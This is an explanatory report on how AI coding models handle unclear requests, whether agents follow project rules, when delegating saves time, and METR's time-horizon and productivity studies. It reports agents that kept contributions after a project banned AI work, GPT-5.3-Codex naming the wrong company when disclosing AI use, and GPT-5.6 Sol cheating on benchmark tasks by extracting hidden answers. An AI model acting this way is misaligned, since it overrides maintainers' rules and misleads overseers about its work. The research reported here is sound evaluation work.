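The user can see a cream background, but may not notice that the request left open what the program should do. One proposed way to detect this is to have a model write the program several times. If the versions behave differently, the request was probably unclear. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (July 2026), Richter and Papadakis asked whether the request must be clear if the versions agree.

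In one example, the task is to find the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. For a list containing 3, 4.5 and a word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that would return 4.5. The task's tests show that its author wanted the largest whole number, 3. Because the programs all gave the same answer, the user would have had no warning that the request could be read another way.

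The researchers took 378 small Python tasks from a set called MBPP and rewrote each in three ways, making the description ambiguous, leaving out a requirement, or introducing a contradiction. Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each generated ten programs per task. The researchers ran the programs on the same inputs and grouped those that gave identical results. If all ten fell into one group, the model had settled on a single reading of the task, which the researchers call semantic collapse.

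This happened on 50 to 73 percent of the altered tasks, depending on the model and the kind of change. In 23 to 55 percent of the altered tasks, all ten programs agreed and all were wrong, compared with between 10 and 16 percent of the original tasks. For GPT-4.1-mini, it is possible to calculate how often a unanimous answer was wrong:

| Change to the description | All ten programs agreed | All ten agreed and were wrong | Share of unanimous answers that were wrong |
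|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 50% | 23% | 46% |
| Missing a requirement | 56% | 32% | 58% |
| Contradictory | 57% | 50% | 87% |

Agreement among the programs is therefore weak evidence that the model has understood what the user wants. Disagreement is more informative, because the programs differed more, on average, when the description was unclear.

"Wrong" here means that the programs failed the tests written for the original description. A human programmer given the altered description might often fail them too, because the author's intention in the example is hard to guess and no program can satisfy every part of a contradictory request. These results are better evidence that models seldom reveal an ambiguity than that they choose unreasonable readings.

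Ten programs may also be too few to reveal a second reading. If a model produces another reading 10 percent of the time, ten independent attempts have a 35 percent chance of missing it. To be 95 percent confident that other readings make up no more than 1 percent of a model's output, a user would need about 300 identical answers, and these would show only that the model was consistent. Richter and Papadakis estimate that generating that many for the 378 tasks with Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391.

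Asking questions helps, but only if something prompts the model to ask them. In a simulation, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs disagreed, and another model answered as the user. Its success rate on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36 to 51 percent, still below the 76 percent it achieved with the original descriptions. When all the programs shared the same misreading, the model didn't ask a question.

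Including examples in the request may work better. The researchers also altered tasks from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, two sets whose descriptions include sample inputs and outputs. Sonnet 4.5's single-attempt success rate fell by 5 points on HumanEval and 2 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 36 to 67 points on the altered MBPP tasks. Richter and Papadakis say the samples partly made up for the missing information. The tasks and alterations differed between the sets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the samples. But an example takes little effort to write. On the expense page, a user who wants refunds subtracted from the monthly total could add that a purchase of 10.00 and a refund of 4.00 should come to 6.00.

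## Whether coding agents follow a project's written rules

An agent may write dozens of functions in a session after loading a context file, so it has to keep following the file's rules long after reading them. Developers get plenty of advice about these files, such as keeping them under 300 lines or putting instructions at the end, but little of it comes from controlled tests.

### One rule in 1,650 sessions

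*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, May 2026) tested some of this advice in 1,650 sessions with Claude Code. The context file required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. The rule is easy to understand and follow, and a program can check whether the agent followed it. In 200 control sessions without a context file, none of the 1,669 functions had the comment, so the agent added it in other sessions because of the rule.

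Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked between 60 and 68 percent of its functions in McMillan's main comparisons, however the file was arranged. It marked 60 percent with a 25-line file and 64 percent with a 500-line file. It marked 68 percent with the rule near the top and 62 percent with the rule at the bottom. Adding a second file made no difference, and adding two more lowered the figure by about six points. Even a second file that forbade the marking comments had no visible effect, as the model marked 64 percent of functions either way.

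None of these differences was statistically detectable. A further analysis favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. For position and number of files, the experiment could rule out only differences larger than about six points. Results might also differ for a file of several thousand lines.

The task mattered much more. Sonnet marked 84 percent of functions when it built a button, 71 percent when it built an analytics page, and 45 percent when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Only the sidebar task mainly involved changing old code, and none of the old functions had the comment. Sonnet may have followed their example, but the tasks differed in many other ways. The model mattered too. With the same file, Opus 4.6 marked 55 percent of functions and Sonnet marked 68 percent. Opus 4.7 marked 82 percent, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code with extended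 reasoning switched on, so the improvement may not be due to the model.

### The decline within a session

The agent also became less likely to add the comment as a session went on. On average, each further function multiplied the odds of compliance by 0.944, a fall of 5.6 percent. Over 15 further functions, that multiplies the odds by

0.944¹⁵ ≈ 0.42

If the odds that the agent follows the rule start at 4 to 1, or 80 percent (an invented starting point), they end at about 1.7 to 1, or 63 percent. The agent still follows the rule more often than not, but somebody who checked only the first function would overestimate how often it does.

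McMillan noticed this pattern while examining the results and had not planned to test it, so another experiment needs to confirm it. The decline also varied by task. It averaged 17 percent per function on the analytics page and 4.5 percent on the sidebar, and there was no overall decline when the agent added a sign-in system. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function. The agent still marked 55 percent of the remaining functions, so it had not stopped following the rule altogether.

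The cause of this decline is unknown. Each function written without the comment enters the context window and may make the agent more likely to omit the comment from the next one, or the rule may lose influence as more text follows it. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by stopping a session halfway, adding the missing comments by hand and letting the agent continue. If the agent's own omissions cause the decline, compliance should recover.

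### Passing the tests and breaking the rules

Developers also hope that a context file will help an agent solve the task. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each agent tried every task with the developers' own context file, with a model-generated one, and with none. The agents used Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two smaller models.

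Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percent on average and the generated files lowered it by 2 percent, but neither difference was significant. Generated files raised costs by 23 percent on these tasks, and developers' files by up to 19 percent. Agents with a context file read more files and ran more tests. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, a case study of rules for coding agents, cites other research in which an AGENTS.md file reduced running time and token use, so the effect on cost may depend on the project.

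The agents took the files into account. They ran uv, a tool for installing Python libraries, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. Anderson, who repeatedly told a model to use `uv add`, had the opposite experience. The files may not explain the whole difference in uv use, because a project whose context file mentions uv is probably already set up for it, which would also steer an agent toward it. The count also doesn't show how often the agents used `pip install`.

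Gloaguen and colleagues defined success as passing tests, which an agent can do while breaking every naming rule in the file. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, originally titled *Vibe Checker*, measured both whether code worked and whether it followed style instructions. They gave each of 2,195 programming problems five such instructions, such as a maximum line length or a limit on the number of branches in a function. To check whether the code followed them, they mostly used a linter, a program that compares code with a list of style rules without running it.

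The best of 31 models from 2025 followed all five instructions on 47 percent of practical tasks and 41 percent of contest problems. A model with an 86 percent chance of following each instruction, independent of the others, would also follow all five 47 percent of the time (0.86⁵). Adding the instructions reduced the number of programs that passed their tests by about 6 percent on average. The researchers had removed instructions that one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed more than 90 percent of the time. A typical list of project rules would probably include some of those easier instructions.

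### Rules the agent never reads

Many open-source projects keep rules in a contributors' guide, which an agent does not load automatically. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) introduces RepoComplianceBench, a test built from 106 bug reports in 49 projects, each with a rule about AI contributions. Some projects banned these contributions, some required contributors to disclose AI use or run certain checks, and some required a person to do a particular step.

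The four agents opened the file containing the rule in only 12 of 347 runs, excluding cases where the agent loaded it automatically. When they didn't read it, their behavior reflected their defaults. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks 92 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna from July 2026, on 500 tasks with 823 rules from 12 Python projects. The prompt gave the address of the rules and told the agents to consult them first. The agents tried to consult the rules in 29 percent of runs and retrieved any of the text in 13 percent. On average, they broke 43 percent of the rules that applied. One fix to Django passed the full test suite but used `assertTrue` where the project requires `assertIs`.

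The researchers then put all of a project's rules in one local file, which the agents opened in 92 percent of runs. Compliance rose by about 9 points, to 64 percent in one agent program and 67 percent in another. In the second program, compliance with rules about commits (saved sets of changes) rose from 63 to 90 percent. Compliance with style rules rose only from 84 to 86 percent, probably because models already write in the style most Python projects want. Compliance with rules about AI contributions, such as disclosing the use of AI, was still only 31 percent.

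*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models and found that every one scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on rules that opposed its defaults than on rules overall. High compliance with a rule can therefore mean that the rule matches the model's habits.

### Rules in real projects

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (November 2026), Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues examined work that agents had already done in public projects. They collected 621 versions of context files and 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex, and matched each commit to the version in force at the time. They generated a small script for each rule to check whether a commit followed it. Of 14,902 candidate instructions, 2,053 had both a usable script and at least one relevant commit.

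On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8 percent of the relevant commits, but the median was 100 percent. They always followed 54 percent of the rules, never followed 37 percent, and followed 8 percent some of the time.

| Kind of rule | Rules checked | Mean compliance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and running the program | 62 | 70% | 100% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 64% | 100% |
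| Documentation | 340 | 60% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49% | 38% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38% | 0% |
| Development process | 50 | 34% | 0% |

Agents usually followed code-level conventions, such as how to name things, but usually ignored rules about the development process, such as how to format a commit message or name a branch. When the researchers excluded rules with few relevant commits, the difference between implementation and testing rules remained significant, but the low score for development process rules did not. Only seven of those rules had five or more relevant commits. Dang and colleagues got agents to follow about 90 percent of commit rules, so there is little reason to think such rules are inherently hard to follow.

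Copilot averaged 66 percent compliance, Claude Code 52 percent and Codex 51 percent. Only Copilot's lead over Claude Code remained in the stricter analysis. The agents worked on different projects under different rules, so the ranking doesn't show which one follows rules best.

### Can the split be trusted?

Some of the extreme results come from small samples. A quarter of the rules had only one relevant commit, so their compliance had to be 0 or 100 percent. But among rules with at least five relevant commits, 86 percent still had compliance of 0 or 100 percent. If agents had followed every rule 60 percent of the time, independently in each commit, only about 9 percent of rules with five commits would have had such extreme results (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵).

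The scripts checked whole files, not just the lines an agent had changed, so the results for commits to the same file were not independent. One old violation could make every later commit to that file fail, and a file that already followed the rule could make every commit pass.

Many of the scripts were also wrong. A small model had written ten candidates for each rule, and the researchers accepted one if it passed at least two test examples and largely agreed with another candidate. One researcher reviewed 94 accepted scripts by hand and found that only 67 faithfully checked their rule. The most common fault was treating an example in the context file as a requirement. For instance, if a file illustrated a naming convention with one filename, the script might require that exact name. It would then fail nearly every commit, and the rule would appear among those that agents never follow.

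Other errors made compliance look too high. About 62 percent of the accepted scripts reported success on a commit that contained nothing relevant. The researchers filtered out commits with the wrong file types, but commits with irrelevant files of the right type could still get through. Both kinds of error push results towards the extremes. If scripts were faulty at the same rate as in the sample, about 590 of the 2,053 results would come from faulty scripts, compared with 766 rules that agents supposedly never followed. A faulty script can still give the right answer, so the split may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

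Agents may also follow a rule every time without being influenced by it. Voria and colleagues could not observe what the same agents would have done without the rule, whereas McMillan's control sessions showed this. McMillan's marker also had an intermediate compliance rate. A script that passes or fails each commit as a whole could fail a commit with 14 of its 15 functions marked, which would hide partial compliance.

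### Rewording the rule

According to *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), 78 percent of developers in one survey had changed the rules in their context files to correct AI errors, most often by adding prohibitions. The same case study cites an experiment in which only prohibitions improved an agent's performance on their own. But randomly chosen rules did about as well as ones people had selected, and an agent may perform better without following its rules more closely.

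McMillan did not vary the wording of the marker rule. The best comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, who tried three ways to improve compliance. First, they added a sentence to the context file to remind the agent that the project had an AI policy. Second, they quoted the rule itself in that file. Third, they let the agent finish without help and, if it had broken the rule, sent one message that named the rule and asked for a correction. The table shows compliance in percent, with each figure based on about 25 to 30 runs.

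| Rule and model | No help | Reminder | Rule quoted | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23 | 14 | 20 | 81 |
| Disclose AI use: GPT-5.3-Codex | 17 | 31 | 60 | 55 |
| Disclose AI use: GPT-5.5 | 40 | 60 | 76 | 96 |
| Disclose AI use: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 37 | 77 | 97 |
| Run the checks: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54 | 48 | 46 | 97 |
| Run the checks: GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 | 8 | 8 | 100 |
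| Run the checks: GPT-5.5 | 92 | 84 | 92 | 100 |
| Run the checks: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 46 | 42 | 90 |

Quoting the rule made three of the models disclose AI use much more often, but made none of them noticeably more likely to run the checks. So a rule can have almost no effect even when its exact words are in the context window. Feedback worked far better in most cases. The main exception was GPT-5.3-Codex, which often named the wrong company when disclosing AI use, for instance by signing its work as Claude.

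But when a project banned AI contributions, no agent declined on its own, and only 0 to 23 percent withdrew their work after feedback. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions that add to their work and resist those that undo it. The user had asked for the repair, though, and nobody outside the test would receive it, so an agent might reasonably have left the decision to the user. Still, a project that wants to keep AI contributions out cannot rely on agents to exclude themselves.

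### Repeating the rule during the session

If compliance declines as the agent writes, repeating the rule later should help. A developer can automate this with a hook, a command that runs at a fixed point in the agent's loop whether or not the model calls it. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes a hook that checks for signs that the agent is about to submit its work. If the agent has not yet run the failing test, the hook sends a reminder to do so. The prompt already contained this instruction, but adding the hook raised the score on a set of C++ tasks from 62.5 to 72.5. The researchers developed the hook on those same tasks, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

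Zhong and colleagues also had models solve the problem first and then gave them the five style instructions one at a time. On average, models followed all five about 3 to 8 points more often than when they received them together. But on the practical tasks, the repeated editing broke more programs. The number that passed their tests fell by 9 percent, compared with 6 percent when all the instructions came at once.

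McMillan recommends hooks that repeat a rule, but did not test them. Some newer tools use the same idea. *TellOnce* (2026) stores a user's corrections as rules and reminds the agent of the relevant ones before it acts. *ZORO* (2026) requires the agent to give evidence that it followed each rule.

### Enforcing it with a linter or test

A hook can also block an action. The agent then receives the hook's message instead of the result and can try again (*YUL*, 2026). A hook that rejected `pip install` and returned a message to use `uv add` would have dealt with Anderson's problem. Karpathy could have had a linter reject any file that imported DistributedDataParallel. A linter could also check for McMillan's marker, and would find a missing comment in the thirtieth function as reliably as in the first.

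*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* reports that companies that sell coding agents describe context files as advice and recommend hooks for strict requirements. The feedback results suggest why hooks should work, since a linter's error message also names a broken rule after the agent has written the code. But the researchers in that experiment already knew which rule applied to each task. Nobody seems to have compared rewording, repetition and a linter on the same tasks, so the case for enforcement is partly an inference from how the tools work.

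Many rules are hard to enforce this way. Voria and colleagues classified 44 percent of the candidate instructions as clear, concrete and checkable from the files, and their manual review suggests that even this figure is too high. Karpathy's complaint that agents write bloated code, for example, is difficult to turn into a precise check. Other rules concern actions that leave no trace in the code. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, half the violations in otherwise successful runs occurred during the work, as when an agent failed to run the tests before committing. A linter cannot detect that failure, but a hook that monitors the agent's commands can.

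Someone also has to write the script that checks a rule, and a vibe coder will probably ask a model to do it. About 71 percent of the scripts that Voria and colleagues reviewed were faithful to their rule. Dang and colleagues used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 and tested each script on an example that followed the rule, one that broke it and one to which it did not apply. Human reviewers accepted 87 percent of a sample of these scripts. A user who can't read the script can still try it on a file that follows the rule and another that breaks it.

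## When delegating a task saves time: a calculation

Most ways of making a model follow an unusual instruction take the user time, whether to write a longer explanation, set up a hook or give another round of feedback. Whether delegation is still worthwhile depends mainly on how long the user would take to write the code by hand.

### The rule

Let H be the time the task takes by hand. A person who delegates it spends time S specifying what the model should do and time V checking the result. The person accepts the result with probability p. Otherwise they discard it and do the task by hand, which adds H.

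Some costs come later. With probability q, a serious fault gets past the check and costs L to put right. C is comprehension debt, the later work that falls due because nobody understands the code. The expected total is

S + V + (1 − p)H + qL + C

Delegating saves time when this is less than H. Subtracting (1 − p)H from both sides gives

S + V + qL + C < pH

The left side is the time delegation takes, and the right side is the average amount of hand work it avoids. People also write faulty code and forget how their own programs work, so q and C should include only the risk and debt that delegation adds.

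The calculation below uses invented figures, with times in minutes. It sets C to zero, which favours delegation. Later sections cover the evidence on C.

| Task | H | S | V | p | qL | Cost of delegating | Hand work avoided (pH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine feature | 120 | 10 | 15 | 0.7 | about 0 | 25 | 84 |
| Unusual code | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0.3 | about 0 | 30 | 9 |
| Login system, code unread | 120 | 10 | 2 | 0.7 | 150 | 162 | 84 |
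| Login system, code read | 120 | 10 | 30 | 0.7 | 15 | 55 | 84 |

Delegating the routine feature saves 59 minutes on average, even though the model fails three times in ten. Delegation would still break even at a success rate of 21 percent (25/120).

Delegating the unusual code saves no time at any success rate, because specifying and checking it take 30 minutes, as long as writing it. A programmer would more likely repair a poor result than throw it away, but if repairs took 10 minutes, delegation would still take 37 minutes on average (15 + 15 + 0.7 × 10), 7 minutes longer than writing the code by hand.

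A serious fault in the login system means 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, of lost time. The chance of one is 5 percent if the user only tries logging in and 0.5 percent if the user reads the code. Reading the code takes 28 minutes longer but reduces the expected time lost to faults by 135 minutes. It also lowers p slightly, because the user rejects some results they would otherwise have accepted, but not enough to change the outcome.

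With the same probabilities, reading the code saves time only if a fault would waste more than about ten hours (28/0.045 minutes). That supports Willison's advice to vibe-code projects where a bug would hurt nobody. Somebody who can't read code doesn't have this choice, and might do better to use an established login service.

### How a default enters the calculation

When the user wants the common form of something, a strong default raises p, and it lowers S because the user can leave out most of the details. If the code is unusual, the default lowers p and raises S, since the user has to explain what to do and why the usual solution is wrong. Unusual code can also have a small H, as with Karpathy's gradient routine, which he could write quickly himself.

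The rule limits how much explaining is worthwhile. In the earlier invented example of prior odds, a weak instruction produced the requested form 34 percent of the time and a strong one 91 percent. On a task that takes 30 minutes by hand, the strong instruction saves 17 more minutes on average, so it should take no more than 17 minutes longer to write. On a two-hour task the limit is 68 minutes. An instruction that a project can reuse, such as a linter rule, can take longer to write because it saves time on many tasks.

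The value of p also depends on what the user will accept. A version of nanochat with DDP might well have satisfied someone who wanted only a working chatbot, but not Karpathy. A vibe coder who accepts whatever runs will have a high p, but this may lead to a higher q or C later.

### Trying again

After a failure, the user can ask again instead of doing the job by hand. If attempts were independent, at least one of two attempts at p = 0.7 would succeed 91 percent of the time, and retrying until one succeeded would take (S + V)/p on average. For the routine feature, that is 36 minutes, compared with 61 for making one attempt and doing the work by hand if it fails.

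Attempts at the same task are not independent, however. METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose the model succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results. A first attempt at a randomly chosen task then has a 50 percent chance (1/3 + 1/6). But a failure is evidence that the task is one the model can't do:

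P(success on attempt 2 | failure on attempt 1) = (1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/6

After two failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls to 1 in 10. If each attempt takes 20 minutes to request and check, and the task takes two hours by hand, the second attempt breaks even and the third loses 8 minutes on average. So a user should usually give up on plain reruns sooner than the success rate of first attempts suggests.

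A strong default can cause repeated failure by leading every attempt to the same unwanted solution. Feedback changes the odds because it gives the model new information. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, telling an agent which rule it had broken often worked where the original instruction had not. The calculation should therefore use a higher p for a retry after a specific correction than for a second run of the same prompt.

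### When waiting counts

The rule leaves out the time the agent takes to run. If the user does other work meanwhile, they lose little time beyond the effort of switching between tasks. If the user has to wait, the running time should be added to S and V on the left side. Delegating the routine feature would then save time only if the wait were shorter than 59 minutes. Someone with a deadline should count the running time in either case.

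People who use agents heavily tend to run several at once. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that in October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents. But a person still has to specify and check every task. In the routine feature example, each feature takes an average of 61 minutes of a person's time, including work done by hand after the agent fails. In an eight-hour day, a person could finish about eight features, compared with four by hand, and running more than four agents would not raise that number.

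Long tasks may also need attention while the agent is running. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, over the six months it covers, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Those interventions reduce the time saved by delegating, even when the task succeeds.

For large-scale use of agents, the calculation should also include the fee, converted into hours of labour. The Rundown AI reports that the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, which is equivalent to 24 hours of labour at a wage of $100 an hour. The fee for an expense page is far smaller.

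### Mollick's version

Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania's business school published a similar rule in *Management as AI superpower*, a January 2026 post on the blog One Useful Thing. His rule has three variables: how long the task takes a person, how likely the AI is to produce something acceptable on a given attempt, and how long it takes to request, wait for and evaluate a result. The last combines S, V and the waiting time.

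Mollick applies this calculation to GDPval, a test in which OpenAI compared AI models with experienced professionals from many fields. The tasks took experts an average of seven hours, and checking an AI's answer took an hour. Judges rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than an expert's 72 percent of the time. He calculates that someone who tried the AI first on every task and redid the failures by hand would save three hours per task.

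By the rule above, delegating avoids about 5 hours of work by hand (0.72 × 7), and checking takes 1 hour. That saves about 4 hours before prompting and waiting, so the three-hour figure allows about an hour for those. The 72 percent is also only an approximation of p. A judge may prefer one of two reports but find both unacceptable, and a programmer may reject good code because it doesn't fit the project.

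The larger difference is that Mollick has no term for a fault that gets past the check, or for the time lost later because nobody understands the work. These omissions matter little for a report that somebody reads once, but they can change the answer for software in use, as they do for the login system whose code nobody read. Without q and L, not reading the code appears to save 28 minutes with no downside.

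Few of Mollick's students had ever coded, yet in four days they had prototypes, most with a working core feature. Hand time isn't a useful measure for people who can't program, because they will go without the program if the model fails. The rule still works if H is replaced by the time they would be willing to spend to get the program. That makes delegation attractive even when p is low, which may be why vibe coding appeals to them.

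Mollick recommends giving clearer instructions, getting better at feedback, and finding quicker ways to evaluate results. He thinks expertise in the subject helps with all three. One reader objected that explaining a task and judging the result often change what a person wants, so the time isn't simply overhead. On the expense page, the user might realise only after seeing the first version that it needs a place for refunds. Some of S and V would then be design work the user would have had to do anyway.

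### Are easily checked tasks the ones to delegate?

Karpathy's tokenizer suggests a simpler rule, that of delegating whatever is easy to check. He could compare the tokenizer's output with that of a version he trusted, which made both V and q small. Reinforcement learning also depends on checkable results, so p is often higher for such tasks.

But a quick check is useful only if it catches the faults that matter. Briefly trying out the expense page would miss the purchase recorded in the wrong month.

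Whether delegating saves time also depends on how long the task would take by hand. Suppose a change takes 5 minutes by hand, 4 minutes to describe and 1 minute to check. Delegating it saves nothing, even though the check is short. Now suppose a task takes ten hours by hand, half an hour to specify and two hours to check, and the model succeeds half the time. Delegating it takes 2.5 hours and avoids an average of 5 hours of work, so it saves time despite the long check.

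Automated tests can let the user do most of the work of checking at the start instead of repeating it for every change. If a test system takes 600 minutes to build and covers 100 changes, it adds 6 minutes to each. For a single expense page, the test system would take longer to build than the page. Skipping review can mean moving the work of checking elsewhere. Luu estimates that Centaur, the processor company that released unreviewed designs, put about 55 percent of its effort into testing. He thinks randomised testing takes fairly little effort to set up, so smaller projects can use it too.

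### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons, described earlier, are the best-known attempt to relate p to the length of a task. A model should succeed on half of the tasks that are as long as its 50 percent horizon, and on 80 percent of those as long as its 80 percent horizon.

| Models | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Best public models, February–March 2026 | about 12 h | about 1.5 h |
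| AI companies' internal models, same period | probably 16 h or more | probably 3–4 h |

The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform*, by the forum user tdo (2025). The others come from a METR risk report of May 2026, as summarised in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 1.5-hour figure could plausibly be anything from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, and the 12-hour figure is even less certain.

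METR added longer tasks in its November update because its older ones could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that AI can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. In Metavert's comparison of earlier models, the 80 percent horizon, meaning the length of task a model finishes 80 percent of the time, was four to ten times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. If that still holds and the working week is a 50 percent figure, Astra's 80 percent horizon would be between 4 and 10 hours.

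METR's curve also gives a success rate for other lengths. If T is the 50 percent horizon and t is the length of the task,

p / (1 − p) = (T / t)ᵇ

With T at 12 hours and the 80 percent horizon at 1.5 hours, 8ᵇ must equal 4, so b is 2/3. A two-hour task then has success odds of 6 to the power 2/3, which is 3.3 to 1, or a 77 percent success rate.

The success rate needed to save time depends on the task, so neither horizon is a cut-off for delegation. The routine feature needed a rate of only 21 percent, because each attempt took 25 minutes and a successful one avoided two hours of work. A task that is slow to check needs a much higher rate. If specifying and checking take half as long as doing the job, delegating loses time when the success rate is below 50 percent.

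### Why a benchmark's p may not hold in your repository

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's method, estimated how long its 170 tasks take humans by using skilled people without task-specific context, whom METR compares to new employees or freelance contractors. Someone who knows a codebase well may need far less time. Suppose a task takes a newcomer two hours and the code's owner 40 minutes. If p is 0.77 and specifying and checking take 25 minutes, delegation saves the newcomer 67 minutes and the owner 6.

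The benchmark tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that software can check. METR found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers of real projects rejected half of the changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, for poor quality or broken conventions. A strong default would lead a model to break conventions in this way. If maintainers reject half of the changes that pass, a model that passes the tests 80 percent of the time has a p of 0.4.

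Some runs scored as successes involve cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. A user who relies on tests alone would accept work like this, so cheating would raise q as well as lower the true p.

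Figures from real workplaces are lower. The Rundown AI reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The curve calculated above, for models from early 2026, predicts 72 percent at three hours and 61 percent at six. The OpenAI figures are stricter because they count only tasks finished without human help. Both figures had roughly doubled or more since March, but researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices may explain some of the improvement.

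The kind of task can matter more than its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. An average success rate for the whole company would mislead someone doing either kind of work. The standard the work must meet matters too. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

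Errors in METR's human times probably matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that a systematic error as large as the variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On the curve above, that would put the success rate for a two-hour task between 65 and 85 percent. Throughout that range, the routine feature would be worth delegating and the unusual code would not.

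A user can get a more relevant p by recording how long each task took to specify and check, and whether the result was acceptable. Fourteen successes in 20 tasks would suggest a rate of 70 percent, give or take about 20 points. That is often precise enough, because many tasks are far from the break-even point. It helps to keep separate records for routine and unusual work, and to estimate H in writing before delegating, since a finished solution can make the job look easier than it was. The estimate may still be wrong, so trials that time developers with and without AI are a better test of the savings.

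## Trials that timed developers with and without AI

Once somebody has delegated a task, nobody finds out how long it would have taken by hand. A randomised trial gets round this by comparing averages. Researchers collect many tasks, let chance decide which ones the developers may do with AI, and calculate

change in time = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1

Results are given as the change in time with AI, so −20 percent means that tasks took a fifth less time. Some trials assign people instead of tasks to the groups with and without AI, and some count how many tasks people finish in a week.

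### What random assignment settles

Developers who can choose when to use AI will probably use it on tasks that suit it, so comparing their times with and without AI partly measures their choices. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI prevents this. With enough tasks, both groups contain a similar mix of easy and hard ones, so a large difference in average time is very likely an effect of AI.

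The average time saved doesn't show how often AI helped. Suppose two tasks took 1 and 3 hours with AI, and two similar tasks took 2 and 4 hours without it. AI may have saved an hour on each task (1 instead of 2, and 3 instead of 4), or it may have saved three hours on one and added an hour to the other (1 instead of 4, and 3 instead of 2). The average saving is one hour either way, and the trial can't show which happened because nobody does the same task both ways.

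Timing alone also leaves out qL, the expected loss from faults that get past the check. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that randomised field experiments compare having AI with not having it, so they do not show how much a better model would add.

### METR's trial of 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, which METR ran. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects had high standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each issue, whether the developer could use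 AI. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They reported their own times and usually recorded their screens. For AI, they mostly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models of early 2025.

The developers completed 246 issues, which took about two hours each. Issues took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the issues randomly assigned to the AI group happened to be somewhat longer, and Becker and colleagues used the developers' time forecasts to correct for that.

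The exact figure depends on the kind of average. METR's method averages the proportional change across issues. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed the public data and found that total hours rose by 24 percent after the same correction, mainly because times with AI varied more. With only 16 developers, the interval also depends on the statistical method. A method designed for small samples gives a range from 0.2 percent shorter to 41.6 percent longer. There is therefore only borderline evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but strong evidence that it didn't save them much time. AI could still have helped on anywhere between 3 and 82 percent of the issues.

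Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- The developers knew the code very well, and AI slowed them more on the issues they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, and the developers said AI did worse in such surroundings.
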